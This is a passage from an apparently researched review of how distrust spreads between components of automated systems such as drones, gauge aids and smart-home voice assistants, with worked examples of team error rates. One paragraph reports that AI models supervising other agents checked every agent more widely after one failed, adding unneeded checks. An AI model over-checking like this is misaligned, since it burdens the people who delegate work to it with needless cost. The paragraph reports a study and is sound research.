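The explanation also combines two conditions that can occur separately, heavy workload and lack of choice. Survey respondents reading about an imagined flight had no workload and could take as long as they wanted to consider each device. Contagion was still strong, so it doesn't require heavy workload. Rice and Geels's participants likewise lost trust in perfect aids without a tracking task to distract them. Lack of choice fits the surveys better than workload does, because a passenger can't decline to use the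 landing gear.

Lack of choice could matter because it limits what people can learn. Lee and Moray's operators could run any subsystem by hand, compare the result with the automation's and hand control back if they were satisfied, whereas a passenger can't test anything. If so, more choice would reduce contagion only if people used it to check the parts that hadn't failed.

### Does experience protect against contagion?

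In most studies of trust in several components, students use the system for a single short session. Lopez and colleagues name only three studies that ran over several days: two by Lee and Moray and one by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan (2000). These three are among the few that found component-specific trust.

This pattern fits the Bayesian example of the new car, in which a failure mattered less the more often the other function had worked. But three studies are not much evidence, and they differed in more than length. Lee and Moray's operators also had manual control and subsystems that did different jobs.

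The best-known test with experienced people appears in *Is the Pull-Down Effect Overstated?* (2024) by Lyons, Mator and colleagues. Dolan reports that 13 current and retired fighter pilots sat in a realistic cockpit simulator and commanded four simulated drones in each of six scenarios. All the drones worked perfectly in two scenarios, and one drone was unreliable in each of the other four.

Slides that Mator and Piper presented while the study was still under way describe the task in more detail. The faulty drone lagged behind in formation and then corrected itself. If a pilot didn't report the error within 20 seconds, an air battle manager pointed it out over the headset. After each scenario, the pilot chose one drone to strike a ground target and rated his trust in the drones on a seven-point scale.

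The pilots did not trust the reliable drones significantly less when another drone was unreliable, but they found the unreliable drone more demanding to work with. Lyons told Dolan that the study found no evidence that a bad experience with one technology affects how people see similar ones, but that it was a single study with a small sample and needs replication.

How large an effect could 13 pilots have revealed? Suppose that the researchers compare each pilot's average rating of the sound drones when another drone failed with his average rating when none did. With the usual 5% threshold for significance, 13 pilots give an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least 0.85 standard deviations, measured by how much the difference varies from pilot to pilot. If that standard deviation is one point on the seven-point scale, then:

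- The study would probably detect an average loss of 0.85 points.
- It would miss an average loss of half a point about 60% of the time.
- It would miss an average loss of a quarter of a point almost 90% of the time.

One should also expect a small loss of trust in this study. If a quarter of the lost trust spread to the sound drones, trust in the faulty drone would have to fall by 3.4 points before the study could reliably detect any contagion. That would be an extreme reaction to a drone that lagged briefly and recovered. The researchers recruited three fewer pilots than the 16 they had planned, but the full number would not have changed this much. The study is good evidence against the nearly complete contagion that Keller and Rice's participants showed, but it provides little evidence for or against partial contagion.

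The pilots had to pick one of the four drones for the strike, so avoiding the faulty one shows only that they trusted it less than the others. A pilot who had lost some trust in all four would make the same choice. Giving pilots another option, such as carrying out the strike themselves, would show whether their trust in the other three had fallen too.

Even if the pilots did keep their trust separate, flying experience may not be the reason. They knew a great deal about aircraft, but these drones were new to them. They also learned which drone had failed even when they missed the error, help that participants in many other experiments did not have. No group of students did the same task, so the study can't show that students would have reacted differently.

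In some scenarios, the researchers gave the drones different names and suggested that they had different capabilities. Lyons was surprised that this made no difference. But if distrust wasn't spreading in the first place, making the drones more distinct could not have reduced the spread, so the result is weak evidence against the similarity explanation.

### Do some people expect machines to be perfect?

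People may also differ in how they interpret a single error. Psychologists use the term "perfect automation schema" for the belief that machines perform flawlessly or not at all. Mator and Piper planned to measure it in the pilots with six statements, including "If an automated system makes an error, then it is broken."

Someone who believes this should lose a great deal of trust in the part that fails. Whether she also loses trust in the other parts depends on what she thinks is broken. If she thinks the car is broken, she should also distrust the lane keeping, but if she thinks only the cruise control is broken, she has no reason to doubt anything else. The trait might therefore strengthen contagion mainly in people who already see the parts as one system.

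Research on people's high expectations of machines is mixed, even for single machines. Ross describes an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people had to find camouflaged soldiers in photographs. Before they began, they expected a machine partner to be more accurate than a human one, but this difference disappeared after practice. If high expectations fade this quickly, they should matter most among new users, and the explanation based on them would partly be another form of the inexperience explanation.

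Ross's own results went against the idea that people forgive humans more readily than machines. After an obvious error, participants were less likely to agree with the adviser's next recommendation if they thought the adviser was a person than if they thought it was a robot. This comparison measures behaviour on the next trial rather than belief in perfect machines, but it makes it harder to assume that mistakes always reduce trust in machines more than trust in humans.

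A link between the schema and contagion remains a conjecture. To test it, researchers would need to measure the belief before a failure and see whether it predicts both the total amount of distrust and the share that spreads. The 13 pilots are far too few for that, because with so small a sample researchers could reliably detect only a very strong correlation.

### Why does trust in the sound part sometimes rise?

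Lopez and colleagues found that one part's failure improved trust in other parts, which none of the four explanations predicts. When a single voice assistant controlled all four rooms of their smart home, trust in the unreliable living-room lighting fell from 47 to 21 on a scale from 0 to 100. Trust in the three reliable rooms rose from about 46 to between 63 and 68. The average spillover ratio was −0.74, a strong contrast effect.

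Lopez and colleagues cite Ross as an earlier report of the same effect, but her evidence is weaker than the citation suggests. When participants believed that both advisers were people, they rated a good adviser 7.21 alongside a poor one and 6.65 alongside another good one. This difference could easily have arisen by chance (p = .16). Ross concludes more generally that the size and direction of the bias depended on what kind of agent people thought they were working with.

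The simplest explanation of contrast is that people compare the rooms. A person who has only seen lighting that works has nothing to compare it with and may rate it near the middle of the scale. Once one room starts failing on 40% of trials, the others look excellent. If comparison is the whole explanation, the higher ratings may partly reflect how people use the scale, and people might not expect the sound rooms to fail less often than before. However, participants also automated the sound rooms more often after the failures began, so the change wasn't confined to the ratings.

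Another possibility is that participants were simply learning. They gave their first ratings after 12 trials and their second after 48 more. The first ratings, about 46, were much too low for lighting that had never failed, so they should have risen with further success whatever happened in the living room. Lopez and colleagues acknowledge this. The experiment had no group whose four rooms all kept working, which would have shown how much of the rise was due to learning. But learning doesn't explain why trust in the working rooms stayed flat when each room had its own assistant, since those participants had just as many trials.

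The assistant's reports of its own failures might explain that difference. When the living-room lighting failed, the assistant reported that it had not adjusted the lights correctly. Until then, participants couldn't know whether it would report a failure, so its reports of success meant little. Once it had reported failures in one room, its reports of success in the other rooms became more believable. With four assistants, one assistant's failure reports would be weaker evidence that the other three would report theirs. The experiment didn't test this explanation, but researchers could test it by having the assistant stay silent about its errors and letting participants discover them.

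Lopez and colleagues suggest that human qualities, such as a voice and a name, may turn contagion into contrast. That would fit Ross's results with human advisers, but not the Lopez researchers' own four-assistant group, which heard more voices and showed no contrast.

Trusting the other parts more after one fails can also be sound reasoning. Suppose a carmaker announces that exactly one of a car's four driving aids has a defective sensor, without saying which. The driver should give each aid a 25% chance of being the defective one. If the cruise control then fails in a way that only the defect could cause, the chance that the lane keeping is defective drops to zero. A failure lowers trust in other parts when it suggests a shared cause, but raises trust in them when it shows that only the failed part is at fault. Researchers who want to know whether contrast is an error must therefore find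 out what participants believed about the number of faulty parts.

### Which explanation fits best?

The table compares the main studies. It leaves out the swarms, because neither swarm study measured trust in the working robots separately.

| Study | Similarity of parts | Workload | Experience with the parts | Result for sound parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and Moray | Different subsystems of one plant | Moderate, with manual control available | Several days | No contagion |
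| Keller and Rice | Nearly identical gauge aids | High, with a tracking task | One short session | Strong contagion |
| Rice and Geels | Nearly identical gauge aids | Lower, with no tracking task | One short session | Contagion |
| Mehta and colleagues | Very different devices and people | None, since participants read a story | None | Contagion |
| Ross, robot advisers | Same or different types | Moderate, with limited time | Brief | Lower ratings beside a poor partner |
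| Ross, human advisers | Two people | Moderate, with limited time | Brief | Contrast, not significant |
| Lopez and colleagues, one voice | Same job in different rooms | Low, at participants' own pace | Under an hour, with feedback | Contrast |
| Lyons and colleagues | Similar drones | Fairly high | Expert pilots, new to the drones | No significant contagion in a small sample |
| Atchley | Different tasks | Three tasks at once | Three blocks | No contagion, but faulty task |

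Workload explains the results worst, because contagion appeared among people who were only reading and did not clearly appear among pilots who had four drones to watch. Similarity explains them somewhat better. It accounts for the results from the gauges and from Atchley's thesis, but those from the imagined flights and the smart home count against it. The replication with twelve crew members and components suggests that similarity may still affect how much trust people lose in each part once distrust has begun to spread.

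Inexperience best explains the difference, if it means not knowing how well each part has worked. Passengers know nothing about the landing gear's record, and their distrust spread widely. Lee and Moray's operators had days to learn about each subsystem, and their distrust stayed with the one that failed. Lopez and colleagues' participants were new to the smart home, but they received feedback on every trial and saw all four rooms work before one began to fail. The pilots, too, always found out which drone had made the error, and this may have mattered more than their years of flying.

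The main exceptions are the experiments by Geels and colleagues and by Walliser and colleagues, in which some contagion remained despite feedback on each aid. The boundary explanation may account for the remaining contagion. People who have learned that one gauge's aid is worse than the rest may still feel they are dealing with a single, somewhat unreliable panel.

This ranking is tentative because no study has varied only experience. The studies with the most experienced participants are also few, and one had only 13 participants. If the ranking is right, students who worked with the gauges for several days should come to treat each aid separately, even with identical aids and an equally busy task.

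## What does the loss of trust cost a human-machine team?

Lost trust does harm only when it changes what someone does. A driver who trusts her lane-keeping system less after the cruise control fails, but uses it exactly as before, is no worse off. In a human-machine team, where people and automated agents have distinct roles and a shared goal, an operator who doubts a reliable aid can harm the team's results by ignoring correct advice, checking it unnecessarily, or hesitating before acting on it. Checking and hesitating also leave her less attention for other work.

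### Ignoring an aid that is right

Suppose an aid is always right and the operator, deciding alone, is right 75% of the time. If she follows the aid in 95% of cases and decides alone in the rest, the team errs in 1.25% of cases (0.05 × 0.25). Then another aid fails, and she starts following the first aid in only 80% of cases. The team now errs in 5% of cases (0.20 × 0.25), four times as often, although neither her accuracy nor the first aid's has changed.

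The general formula is

team's error rate = f × (1 − a) + (1 − f) × (1 − h)

where f is the share of cases in which she follows the aid, a is how often the aid is right and h is how often she is right alone. Each percentage point by which f falls adds a − h percentage points of error, or 0.25 in this example. The cost of lost trust therefore depends on how much better the aid is than the person. For an expert who is right 98% of the time alone, the same fall from 95% to 80% adds only 0.3 points.

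The formula assumes that the operator is no more accurate when she overrides the aid than in other cases. In practice, she may override it mainly when she feels sure of her own judgment. If she is right in 95% of those cases, the team errs just 1% of the time even if she follows the aid in only 80% of cases. In Jackson's thesis on two drones, however, operators' performance fell along with their use of the reliable drone, though the extra work of dealing with the faulty drone may explain part of that.

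### Checking an aid that needs no checking

An operator who checks everything can stay accurate but takes longer. Shaw (2022), in *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration*, reports an experiment funded by the US Air Force in which 161 students supervised four simulated drones. Software labelled the vehicles in each drone's photographs as enemy or friendly. Participants could look at a photograph for up to 2.5 seconds or accept the label without looking. For some participants, all four drones' labels were always right, while for the others, one drone's labels were right only 70% of the time. Some participants in each group learned the drones' accuracy in advance and received feedback after every response.

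Uninformed participants with a faulty drone trusted and checked all four drones about equally. Informed participants gave ratings that better matched each drone's accuracy, but they identified targets only slightly more accurately. Lopez and colleagues describe a drone experiment by Walliser, de Visser and Shaw (2016), reported in *Application of a System-Wide Trust Strategy when Supervising Multiple Autonomous Agents*, that appears to be the same study, so it is safer to count the two as one piece of evidence.

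Checking all the drones equally can be reasonable. Suppose that acting on a wrong label is as bad as losing a minute of work, and that looking at the photograph always reveals the error. A 2.5-second look is then worthwhile if the label has more than a 4.2% chance of being wrong (2.5/60). Someone who knows only that the four drones are wrong 7.5% of the time on average should therefore check them all. Knowing which drone is faulty would let her check only that one, saving 750 seconds (12.5 minutes) if each drone supplies 100 labels. The uninformed participants didn't know this at the start, but they could work it out from the photographs.

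Time spent checking may also explain why better-calibrated trust improved accuracy so little. A participant who looks at every photograph can get the right answer whether or not she trusts the drone, so her distrust would affect her speed rather than her accuracy. Shaw publishes no figures for checking or response time, so the size of this effect is unknown.

Delay can matter more than the lost working time suggests. If a driver travelling at 100 km/h doubts her collision warning and spends one second looking for the hazard before she brakes, she starts braking 28 metres later. Because the warning was right and she obeyed it, a measure of agreement would not detect her loss of trust.

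### Taking over work from the machine

An operator may also do a machine's job herself and neglect her own. In a second experiment that Shaw reports, 30 people defended a no-fly zone for seven minutes in a simulation. Each participant controlled four aircraft in one area, while an automated teammate controlled four in another. Everyone started with $50 and could lose either $10 or $40 of it by scoring too low. Those who could lose $40 stepped into the automated teammate's area more often, but they did not score significantly higher.

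Under the scoring rules, stepping in raised the team's average score only if the automation would miss more than one enemy in four, even for a participant who never missed and had nothing else to do. The team earned 50 points if the automation destroyed a high-value enemy in its own area, earned 30 if the participant did it instead, and lost 30 if the enemy got through. If the automation would succeed with probability p, leaving the enemy to the automation earned 50p − 30(1 − p) points on average, which exceeds 30 when p is above 0.75. The threshold is the same for less valuable enemies.

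Shaw interprets the result as a sign that people under pressure may rely on automation too little and do unnecessary work. But more enemies got through in the automation's area than in the participants' own, so some of the intervention may have been sensible. Fewer enemies got through overall when the stakes were high, which suggests that the participants' extra effort improved safety but lost them points. No aid failed in this experiment either. It shows what people do when they are reluctant to leave a job to a machine, whatever the reason.

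In *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments*, Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues (2023) asked 28 people to use drones to find survivors of an imaginary tornado and bring them supplies. The system suggested flight paths, some good and some poor, and participants could inspect each path before deciding or accept or reject it unseen. Whether they accepted, checked or rejected suggestions was related to how much trust they reported during the task. They also achieved worse rescue results with eight drones and a larger area than with four drones and a smaller one. These findings are consistent with the idea that distrust leads to checking, checking adds work and extra work harms results. But the researchers increased the workload by adding drones and territory, not by lowering trust, so they didn't test that whole sequence.

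A later experiment from the same research programme, *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust* (Scielzo and Lin, 2025), moved the task to an F-16 simulator. The participants were 14 military pilots and 14 people with little or no flying experience. Each participant flew the simulator while directing four collaborative combat aircraft, which are uncrewed aircraft designed to fly alongside a crewed fighter. In each of four missions, they had to decide which of five radar contacts were real targets and which were decoys. A tablet combined the sensor readings into one confidence score for each contact, and participants could open the individual readings to check it.

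Participants reported trusting the system much more in the two missions with mostly good scores than in the two with mostly bad ones, 3.82 against 2.37 on a five-point scale. They also followed its recommendations more often and identified more contacts correctly. Bad advice would produce these large differences even if trust had no effect, because a participant who believes a wrong score attacks a decoy, and one who distrusts it still has to work out the answer from the separate readings.

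The evidence that trust itself affected performance is mixed. Participants' trust ratings during the missions did not correlate significantly with accuracy, despite the claim of a relationship in the paper's discussion section. Trust scores from a questionnaire after each mission did correlate with accuracy (r = 0.41), but by then participants had learned which of their decisions were wrong, which could have lowered their trust. People who reported a heavier workload were less accurate in only one of the four missions. The paper's table and text are also inconsistent about which recommendations were bad in two of the missions.

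Neither Hartzler and colleagues nor Scielzo and Lin tested a reliable aid alongside one that failed. To measure how contagion affects performance, researchers would need to keep one aid perfect for everyone, let a second aid fail for half the participants, and compare how accurately and quickly the two groups handled the first aid's cases. They would also have to give both groups the same amount of other work, because a failure can add to workload even where no distrust spreads. The fighter pilots in Lyons and colleagues' experiment found the unreliable drone more demanding but did not lose significant trust in the others.

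### When people pass distrust on

Someone can also come to distrust an AI because a colleague does. This differs from contagion between functions because the distrust spreads from one person to another, perhaps to someone who has never seen the AI fail. The spillover ratio doesn't measure this spread, because it compares one person's trust in two components.

In *"If They Didn't Even Trust Their AI Teammate, I Wasn't Going To"*, Duan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied how trust and distrust of an AI teammate spread among 40 participants. Two linked teams, each with two people and one AI, carried out simulated reconnaissance with a remotely piloted aircraft. Distrust of the AI spread more easily than trust, both within and between teams. Within a team, people formed their opinion of the AI by working with it, whereas between teams they were more susceptible to distrust they heard about from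 others. Participants also favoured their own team when judging how far to trust whoever was spreading an opinion. If all four people in each session were participants, the experiment had only ten sessions, and people in the same session influence one another, so the evidence is weaker than it would be from 40 independent participants.

Distrust may reasonably spread more easily than trust. In the example of the new car, one failure multiplied the odds of a hidden flaw by 25, while one success only halved them. When failures are rare, a colleague's report of one is more informative than a report that everything went well, so it should change a listener's mind more.

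The spread of trust and distrust also depends on who expresses them. Duan, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the processes of trust and distrust contagion in Human–AI Teams*, interviewed 36 people who had each worked in a three-member team of humans and AI, and found that both could spread faster when the speaker was trustworthy. The interviews show how people explain their reactions, but not how large those reactions are. *You, Me, and the AI* (2025) reports measurements from two studies, an online experiment and an observational study in which participants had an incentive to perform well. In both, a human teammate's trust in an AI strongly predicted the participant's own trust in it, but this link disappeared when the teammate seemed less trustworthy. The National Academies expect reputation and gossip to matter more as AI systems gain autonomy in particular roles.

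Word of mouth could make contagion between functions worse. An operator who has seen one drone of four fail might tell the next shift that "the drones are unreliable". Her colleagues, who never saw the other three work, would then distrust all four. People who hear about failures secondhand can also easily count the same one more than once. If three colleagues describe one cruise control failure and a listener takes these for three failures, she multiplies the odds of a shared flaw by 25 three times instead of once. Her suspicion then rises from 10% to 99.9%, when one failure should raise it only to 73.5%. A log that records which function failed, and when, would correct both errors.

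It is less clear whether such distrust harms a team's performance. Duan's CV lists a follow-up manuscript under review, titled "(Dis)Trust Contagion Without Performance Contagion". If the results match the title, people may adopt their colleagues' distrust without performing worse.

### When is wider distrust useful?

Lopez and colleagues' processing plant is safe only when every subsystem works. Suppose it has three independent subsystems that each work in 99.9% of hours. The chance of an unsafe hour is about 0.3%. If one subsystem becomes faulty and works in only 95% of hours, the chance rises to 5.2%. If an unsafe hour costs 100 times as much as an hour of lost production, the operator should stop the plant whenever the chance of an unsafe hour exceeds 1%. She is therefore right to shut down all three subsystems, although two are as reliable as before. Since she still has reason to trust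 those two, she should be ready to restart them as soon as engineers have repaired the third.

Lower trust can also correct trust that was too high. Shaw cites earlier work showing that people who place very high trust in an imperfect system may become complacent. The formula for team errors shows when it helps to follow an aid less often. The operator in this table is again right 75% of the time alone:

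| How often the aid is right | Team errors if she follows it in 95% of cases | Team errors if she follows it in 80% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.25% | 5% |
| 90% | 10.75% | 13% |
| 75% | 25% | 25% |
| 60% | 39.25% | 37% |

Following an aid less often reduces an operator's errors only when the aid is worse than she is, but checking it more often can help even when the aid is better. If she had stopped looking at the photographs from a drone that is 90% accurate, and another drone's failure prompted her to look again, she would catch mistakes. Contagion would then improve the team's results by accident, because she had been trusting the first drone too much.

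Shaw also suggests that component-specific trust may be the more accurate strategy only when the components do different things. If one of four identical drones mislabels a vehicle in fog, the operator has good reason to check the other three until the fog clears or an engineer traces the fault to that drone's camera.

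## Does making the parts look and sound separate keep trust separate?

Modular design, which means building a system from parts with defined interfaces, can stop a fault in one part from affecting another, but it can limit contagion only if users also perceive the parts as separate. An operator watching four drones can't tell from the screen whether they run separate programs or copies of the same one. Even if engineers give each drone its own camera, code and power supply, she could still doubt all four after one mislabels a vehicle.

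A system's perceived modularity is the degree to which people see its parts as separate. Designers can try to raise it with colours, shapes, names or voices, or by showing how well each part has worked. These cues might help someone operating several drones remember which one made a mistake, so that she doesn't blame the green drone an hour later for the blue drone's error. They might also change what she infers about causes, for example by suggesting that the drones come from different makers and so don't share a flaw.

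Designers need to know why people distrust the working drones. If people forget which drone failed, any distinctive marking should help. If they suspect that the drones share a flaw, marking should make no difference, and they need to learn something about the software.

### Colours, shapes and names

According to Gestalt psychology, people tend to see items as a group when they are close together, look alike or move together. A row of identical gauges meets the first two conditions, and a formation of identical drones meets all three.

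Bean, Rice and Keller applied this idea to trust in automation in *The effect of Gestalt psychology on the system-wide trust strategy in automation* (2011). Participants worked on a simulated flight and a second task, using subsystems that differed in reliability. According to Lopez and colleagues, the participants applied system-wide trust and performed worse with every subsystem, including the reliable ones. This decline is evidence that contagion harms performance, but it doesn't show how much the look of the screen contributes.

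In *Stereotypical of Us to Stereotype Them* (2018), Kluck, Kohn and colleagues had participants work with four drones to identify targets. The drones looked alike for half the participants and differed in colour, wing shape and size for the other half. Lopez and colleagues report that both trust ratings and compliance showed system-wide trust in both groups. They suggest that participants noticed the differences but still saw each drone as "just another UAV" (uncrewed aerial vehicle).

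This result counts against forgetfulness as the whole explanation, since drones of different colours and sizes should be easy to tell apart. It fits better with the idea that participants suspected a shared flaw, because wing shape is weak evidence about the software that identifies targets. Suppose an operator thinks there is a 50% chance that the drones share that software. If drones with shared software look different 30% of the time, and drones with separate software look different 60% of the time, then seeing different-looking drones should halve the odds of shared software, lowering the chance to 33%. But if appearance is unrelated to software, the chance should stay at 50%. Participants may therefore have had good reason to ignore the wings.

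Different looks may also have reduced contagion without ending it. If the spillover ratio were 0.6 for identical drones and 0.3 for varied ones, both results would be labelled "system-wide trust", even though halving the ratio would be useful to a designer. Testing for such a reduction requires comparing how much trust the two groups lost, as well as checking that both lost trust.

Giving the drones different type names did no better at keeping trust separate among the fighter pilots in Lyons and colleagues' simulator. Mator and Piper explain that the four drones were all "SNAKE", all "LION", or two of each. Lyons suggested to Dolan that pilots may have had too little reason to care about the type in this scenario. Every drone flew in the same formation and could make the strike.

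A shared name may also direct distrust toward other drones of the same type instead of confining it to the faulty one. If a SNAKE lags behind, a pilot might trust the two LIONs as before and the other SNAKE much less, which would be sensible if each type has its own flight software. Averaging trust across the three working drones would hide this difference. Mator and Piper planned interview questions that could better reveal it, about whether pilots would trust a drone of the same type on a similar mission and whether they would trust one of a different type. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Fights On* (2025) describes another experiment, on how similarity between uncrewed aircraft affects decisions made from the cockpit, but gives no results.

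### Showing each part's record

A designer can show users how each part performs instead of hinting that the parts are separate. An operator who knows that one drone is right 70% of the time and the other three are always right doesn't have to remember how each drone has performed or theorize about their software.

In the four-drone experiment by Walliser and colleagues, information about each drone's accuracy helped participants tell the drones apart but did not stop one faulty drone from lowering trust in the other three. With a faulty drone, participants who had this information were also less accurate, more likely to check the labels and slower when they checked. The faulty drone's errors could explain some of the extra checking and lost accuracy, since it makes sense to examine pictures from a drone that is wrong 30% of the time, but they don't explain the lower trust ratings for the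 three accurate drones.

These ratings are unusually good evidence of bias because the researchers told participants each drone's accuracy in advance. A participant who believed that a drone was 100% accurate had no reason to rate it lower when another drone made errors.

Some participants may not have believed it, and feedback alone would have convinced them slowly. A drone that is wrong 26% of the time still gets ten labels in a row right about once in 20 attempts, so after ten correct labels a sceptic could reasonably suspect a substantial error rate. After 100 correct labels, an error rate of only 3% would be about as hard to rule out. But participants gave their ratings after the task, when they had seen most of the evidence, so early caution does little to justify distrust that remained at the end.

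Informed participants received both the accuracy figures and feedback after each response, so the experiment can't show which of the two helped. The difference matters in practice because a carmaker can display how often lane keeping has disengaged on past trips, which is a form of feedback, but can't honestly promise 100% accuracy on the next bend. Shaw concludes that even perfect knowledge of performance may not be enough to prevent system-wide trust. Walliser, de Visser and Shaw later returned to possible remedies in *Exploring system wide trust prevalence and mitigation strategies with multiple autonomous agents* (2023).

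Something similar can happen when an AI model does the supervising. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) measured how much AI models checked the work of other AI agents. After one agent failed, Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models checked the other agents more widely too, even though each agent was distinct and produced its own output. The samples were very small, ten for the condition with disruptions and five for the smooth one, and the study measured the models' behaviour, not an attitude like human trust. Still, a person who delegates supervision to such a model may pay for unnecessary checks even if she hasn't lost any trust herself.

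### One voice or four?

Lopez and colleagues reasoned that if differently shaped drones still seem much alike, people might need to perceive the parts as distinct individuals. They turned to humanness design, which covers features such as speech that help a machine connect and communicate with its user. They cite Nass, Steuer and Tauber, who found in 1994 that people can tell several voices apart even when they all come from one device.

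The experiment included 82 students, split evenly between a one-voice group and a four-voice group. On a simulated phone app, participants set the lights in a living room, bedroom, kitchen and dining room to given levels, either by using a slider or by having a voice assistant do it. The researchers used four female voices from Apple's macOS: Samantha, Moira, Fiona and Karen. The app listed a single assistant for the one-voice group and a separate assistant for each room for the four-voice group.

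All four rooms worked perfectly for the first 12 trials. For the next 48, the living room's reliability fell to 60%. The faultless trials came first because earlier research had found that errors do more damage while trust is still forming. The table shows average trust after each stage, on a scale from 0 to 100, and the share of trials in which participants handed a room to an assistant.

| Measure | One voice, before failures | One voice, after | Four voices, before failures | Four voices, after |
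|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in living room | 47 | 21 | 45 | 24 |
| Average trust in other rooms | 46 | 65 | 45 | 42 |
| Use in living room | 35% | 28% | 35% | 22% |
| Average use in other rooms | 34% | 51% | 36% | 35% |

With four voices, trust fell by 20.9 points in the faulty room and by an average of 3.1 points in the others, though the 3.1-point fall was not statistically significant. With one voice, trust fell by 26.4 points in the faulty room and rose by an average of 19.4 points in the others. The pattern differed significantly between the two groups (p = .002).

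Lopez and colleagues conclude that one voice encouraged system-wide trust and four voices encouraged component-specific trust. This follows from their broad definition, which counts rises as well as falls in trust, but the one-voice result is contrast rather than contagion. They had expected four voices to protect the reliable rooms from the living room's failures, but those rooms lost no trust even with one voice.

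The spillover ratio was 0.15 with four voices and negative with one, so the only hint of contagion came from the group with separate voices. The experiment still suggests that separate voices weaken the connection people make between rooms. That might help where the connection lowers trust, as it does between gauges, but this experiment can't show that it would, because the connection raised trust in the smart home.

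In this case, the weaker connection also left people with less accurate impressions of which rooms had good lighting. By the end, participants with one voice rated the working rooms 44 points above the faulty one, compared with only 18 points for participants with four voices.

The four-voice result is also too imprecise to show whether separate voices prevented contagion or allowed a good deal of it. Individual ratings varied widely, with standard deviations of about 36 points before the failures and 41 after. If the correlation between a participant's two ratings was 0.5, the 95% confidence interval for the change in a typical sound room's rating runs from a fall of about 15 points to a rise of about 9. A fall of 15 points would mean a spillover ratio of about 0.7, which is heavy contagion.

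### Were participants just learning that the lights worked?

Lopez and colleagues consider whether the one-voice group was simply calibrating its trust from a low start rather than showing system-wide trust. They see merit in this explanation, but trust changed in the rooms whose reliability stayed the same while another room's fell, which they take as a strong sign of system-wide trust.

That objection is weak because a room's successes add evidence that it is reliable, so trust should rise even if its reliability stays the same.

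They also argue that different amounts of experience can't explain the difference in trust, because participants in the two groups used the automation about equally. But the averages suggest that participants with one voice used it more. An assistant gave spoken feedback only on rooms that the participant had handed over to it, so during the second stage the average participant with one voice heard about 24 reports of success for each sound room, compared with about 17 for a participant with four voices. Higher trust may have led to more use rather than the other way round.

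But calibration can't be the whole explanation, because even 17 successes should have raised trust in the four-voice group. If trust also rose by 19 points in a one-voice group that saw no failures, neither contrast nor contagion would explain the one-voice result.

### Did the voices change what people did?

Lopez and colleagues found that the number of voices had no significant effect on how people used the assistants. Across both groups, participants handed over the faulty room less often after it began to fail, and they handed over the working rooms more often. There was no clear evidence that this shift depended on the number of voices (p = .295).

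The experiment leaves open whether separate voices change how people act as well as what they report. Average use of the fault-free rooms rose by about 17 percentage points with one voice and fell by about 2 with four, much as the trust ratings did. The test compared how differently the two groups treated the faulty and fault-free rooms, so it could miss a difference that affected all the rooms.

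The study also can't show that the sound of the voices mattered. Participants who heard four voices also saw four assistants listed on the screen, each responsible for one room, and four names without speech might have had the same effect. Participants might also have considered Moira just another assistant because her voice was similar to the others and she did the same job, by the reasoning Lopez and colleagues applied to the drones. If different voices do separate trust where different wing shapes don't, nobody yet knows which difference between voices and wing shapes is responsible.

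Mistakes with the lights also carried no penalty, and such results can't guide the design of a car or a cockpit unless participants care about the outcome. A driver who hears an unfamiliar voice announce a fault at 100 km/h may pay more attention to the fault than to the voice.

### What if the separate voices share one program?

Lopez and colleagues say one advantage of adding voices to an existing smart home is that a company can do it without changing the underlying system. This also makes the method risky, because one program can speak as Samantha in the bedroom and Karen in the kitchen. If a flaw in that program makes the living-room lights fail, the owner has good reason to be wary in every room, but the separate voices make her more likely to blame only one assistant.

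The earlier example of the new car shows how large the resulting error could be. The driver thought there was a 10% chance that the cruise control and the lane keeping shared a flaw, and after the cruise control failed, she rightly expected the lane keeping to fail about 37% of the time. Suppose the carmaker gives the two functions different names and voices, and she therefore puts the chance of a shared flaw at only 1%. After the same failure, she expects the lane keeping to fail about 12% of the time. She underestimates the risk by a factor of about three, because the different names and voices don't make a shared flaw any less likely.

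A mistake about lane keeping could run a car off the road, which is far worse than being left in the dark for a moment by a mistake about the bedroom lights. Separate voices are therefore most dangerous for functions like lane keeping, where designers might most want to preserve trust. People surveyed would report losing less trust, and the company could easily mistake this for an improvement.

A single voice can also mislead people by making products seem more connected than they are. Suppose one assistant controls lamps from one company and a door lock from another, and the two products share nothing except the assistant. When the lamps fail, the owner may doubt the lock because she hears the same voice for both. If the fault is in the lamps and not the assistant, separate names would give her a more accurate picture.

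Telling people who built each part may do more than any of these cues. In the studies of government algorithms, people expected fewer errors from a second state's algorithm after reading that the states used different contractors. They had no colours or voices to tell the algorithms apart, only a reason to think that one didn't share the other's faults. Participants read a story and rated expected errors, so the result can't be compared directly with the drone experiments, but it fits the idea that people want to know about causes.

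An experiment could separate the effect of hearing different voices from the effect of knowing whether one program runs every room. Researchers would give people one voice or four, tell half of each group that one program runs every room and the other half that each room has its own, and then make the system fail in one room. If four voices preserved trust in the other rooms even among people who knew that a single program ran them all, the voices would be creating false confidence. The study would need about 240 people per group, compared with 41 in the smart-home experiment, to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference between two groups, assuming ratings varied as much as they did there.

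A car can display the cause of a fault instead of relying on a voice to imply it. If the cruise control's radar fails, the car can display that fact and add that lane keeping doesn't use radar. If the fault is in a camera that both functions use, the message should name both functions, even if only the cruise control has failed so far.

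## When are the modules of a system independent in fact?

Two functions are independent if the failure of one doesn't change the chance that the other fails. Giving them separate switches, names and voices doesn't make them independent. After the cruise control fails, how far a driver can trust a message that the lane keeping still works depends on how the system was engineered.

### How modular design contains a fault

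*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) uses the standard engineering terms. A fault is a defect, such as a programming mistake. It produces an error, which is a wrong value inside the system. The error may lead to a failure, in which the system stops doing what it should. Engineers try to draw boundaries that errors can't cross, and the area inside such a boundary is called a fault containment region.

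Suppose that the driver's cruise control uses a radar to measure the distance to the car ahead, and her lane keeping uses a camera to find the lane markings. Each runs as a separate program. The cruise control also sends the lane keeping the speed it is about to set, so that the lane keeping can prepare for a bend. Engineers can contain a fault in the cruise control in four ways:

- They define the interface. The planned speed is the only thing the cruise control can send, always as a number in km/h.
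- They isolate resources. Each program has its own memory, power supply and guaranteed share of processor time, so a cruise control program stuck in a loop can't slow the lane keeping.
- They check values at the boundary. The lane keeping rejects a planned speed of 900 km/h and uses the wheel sensors instead.
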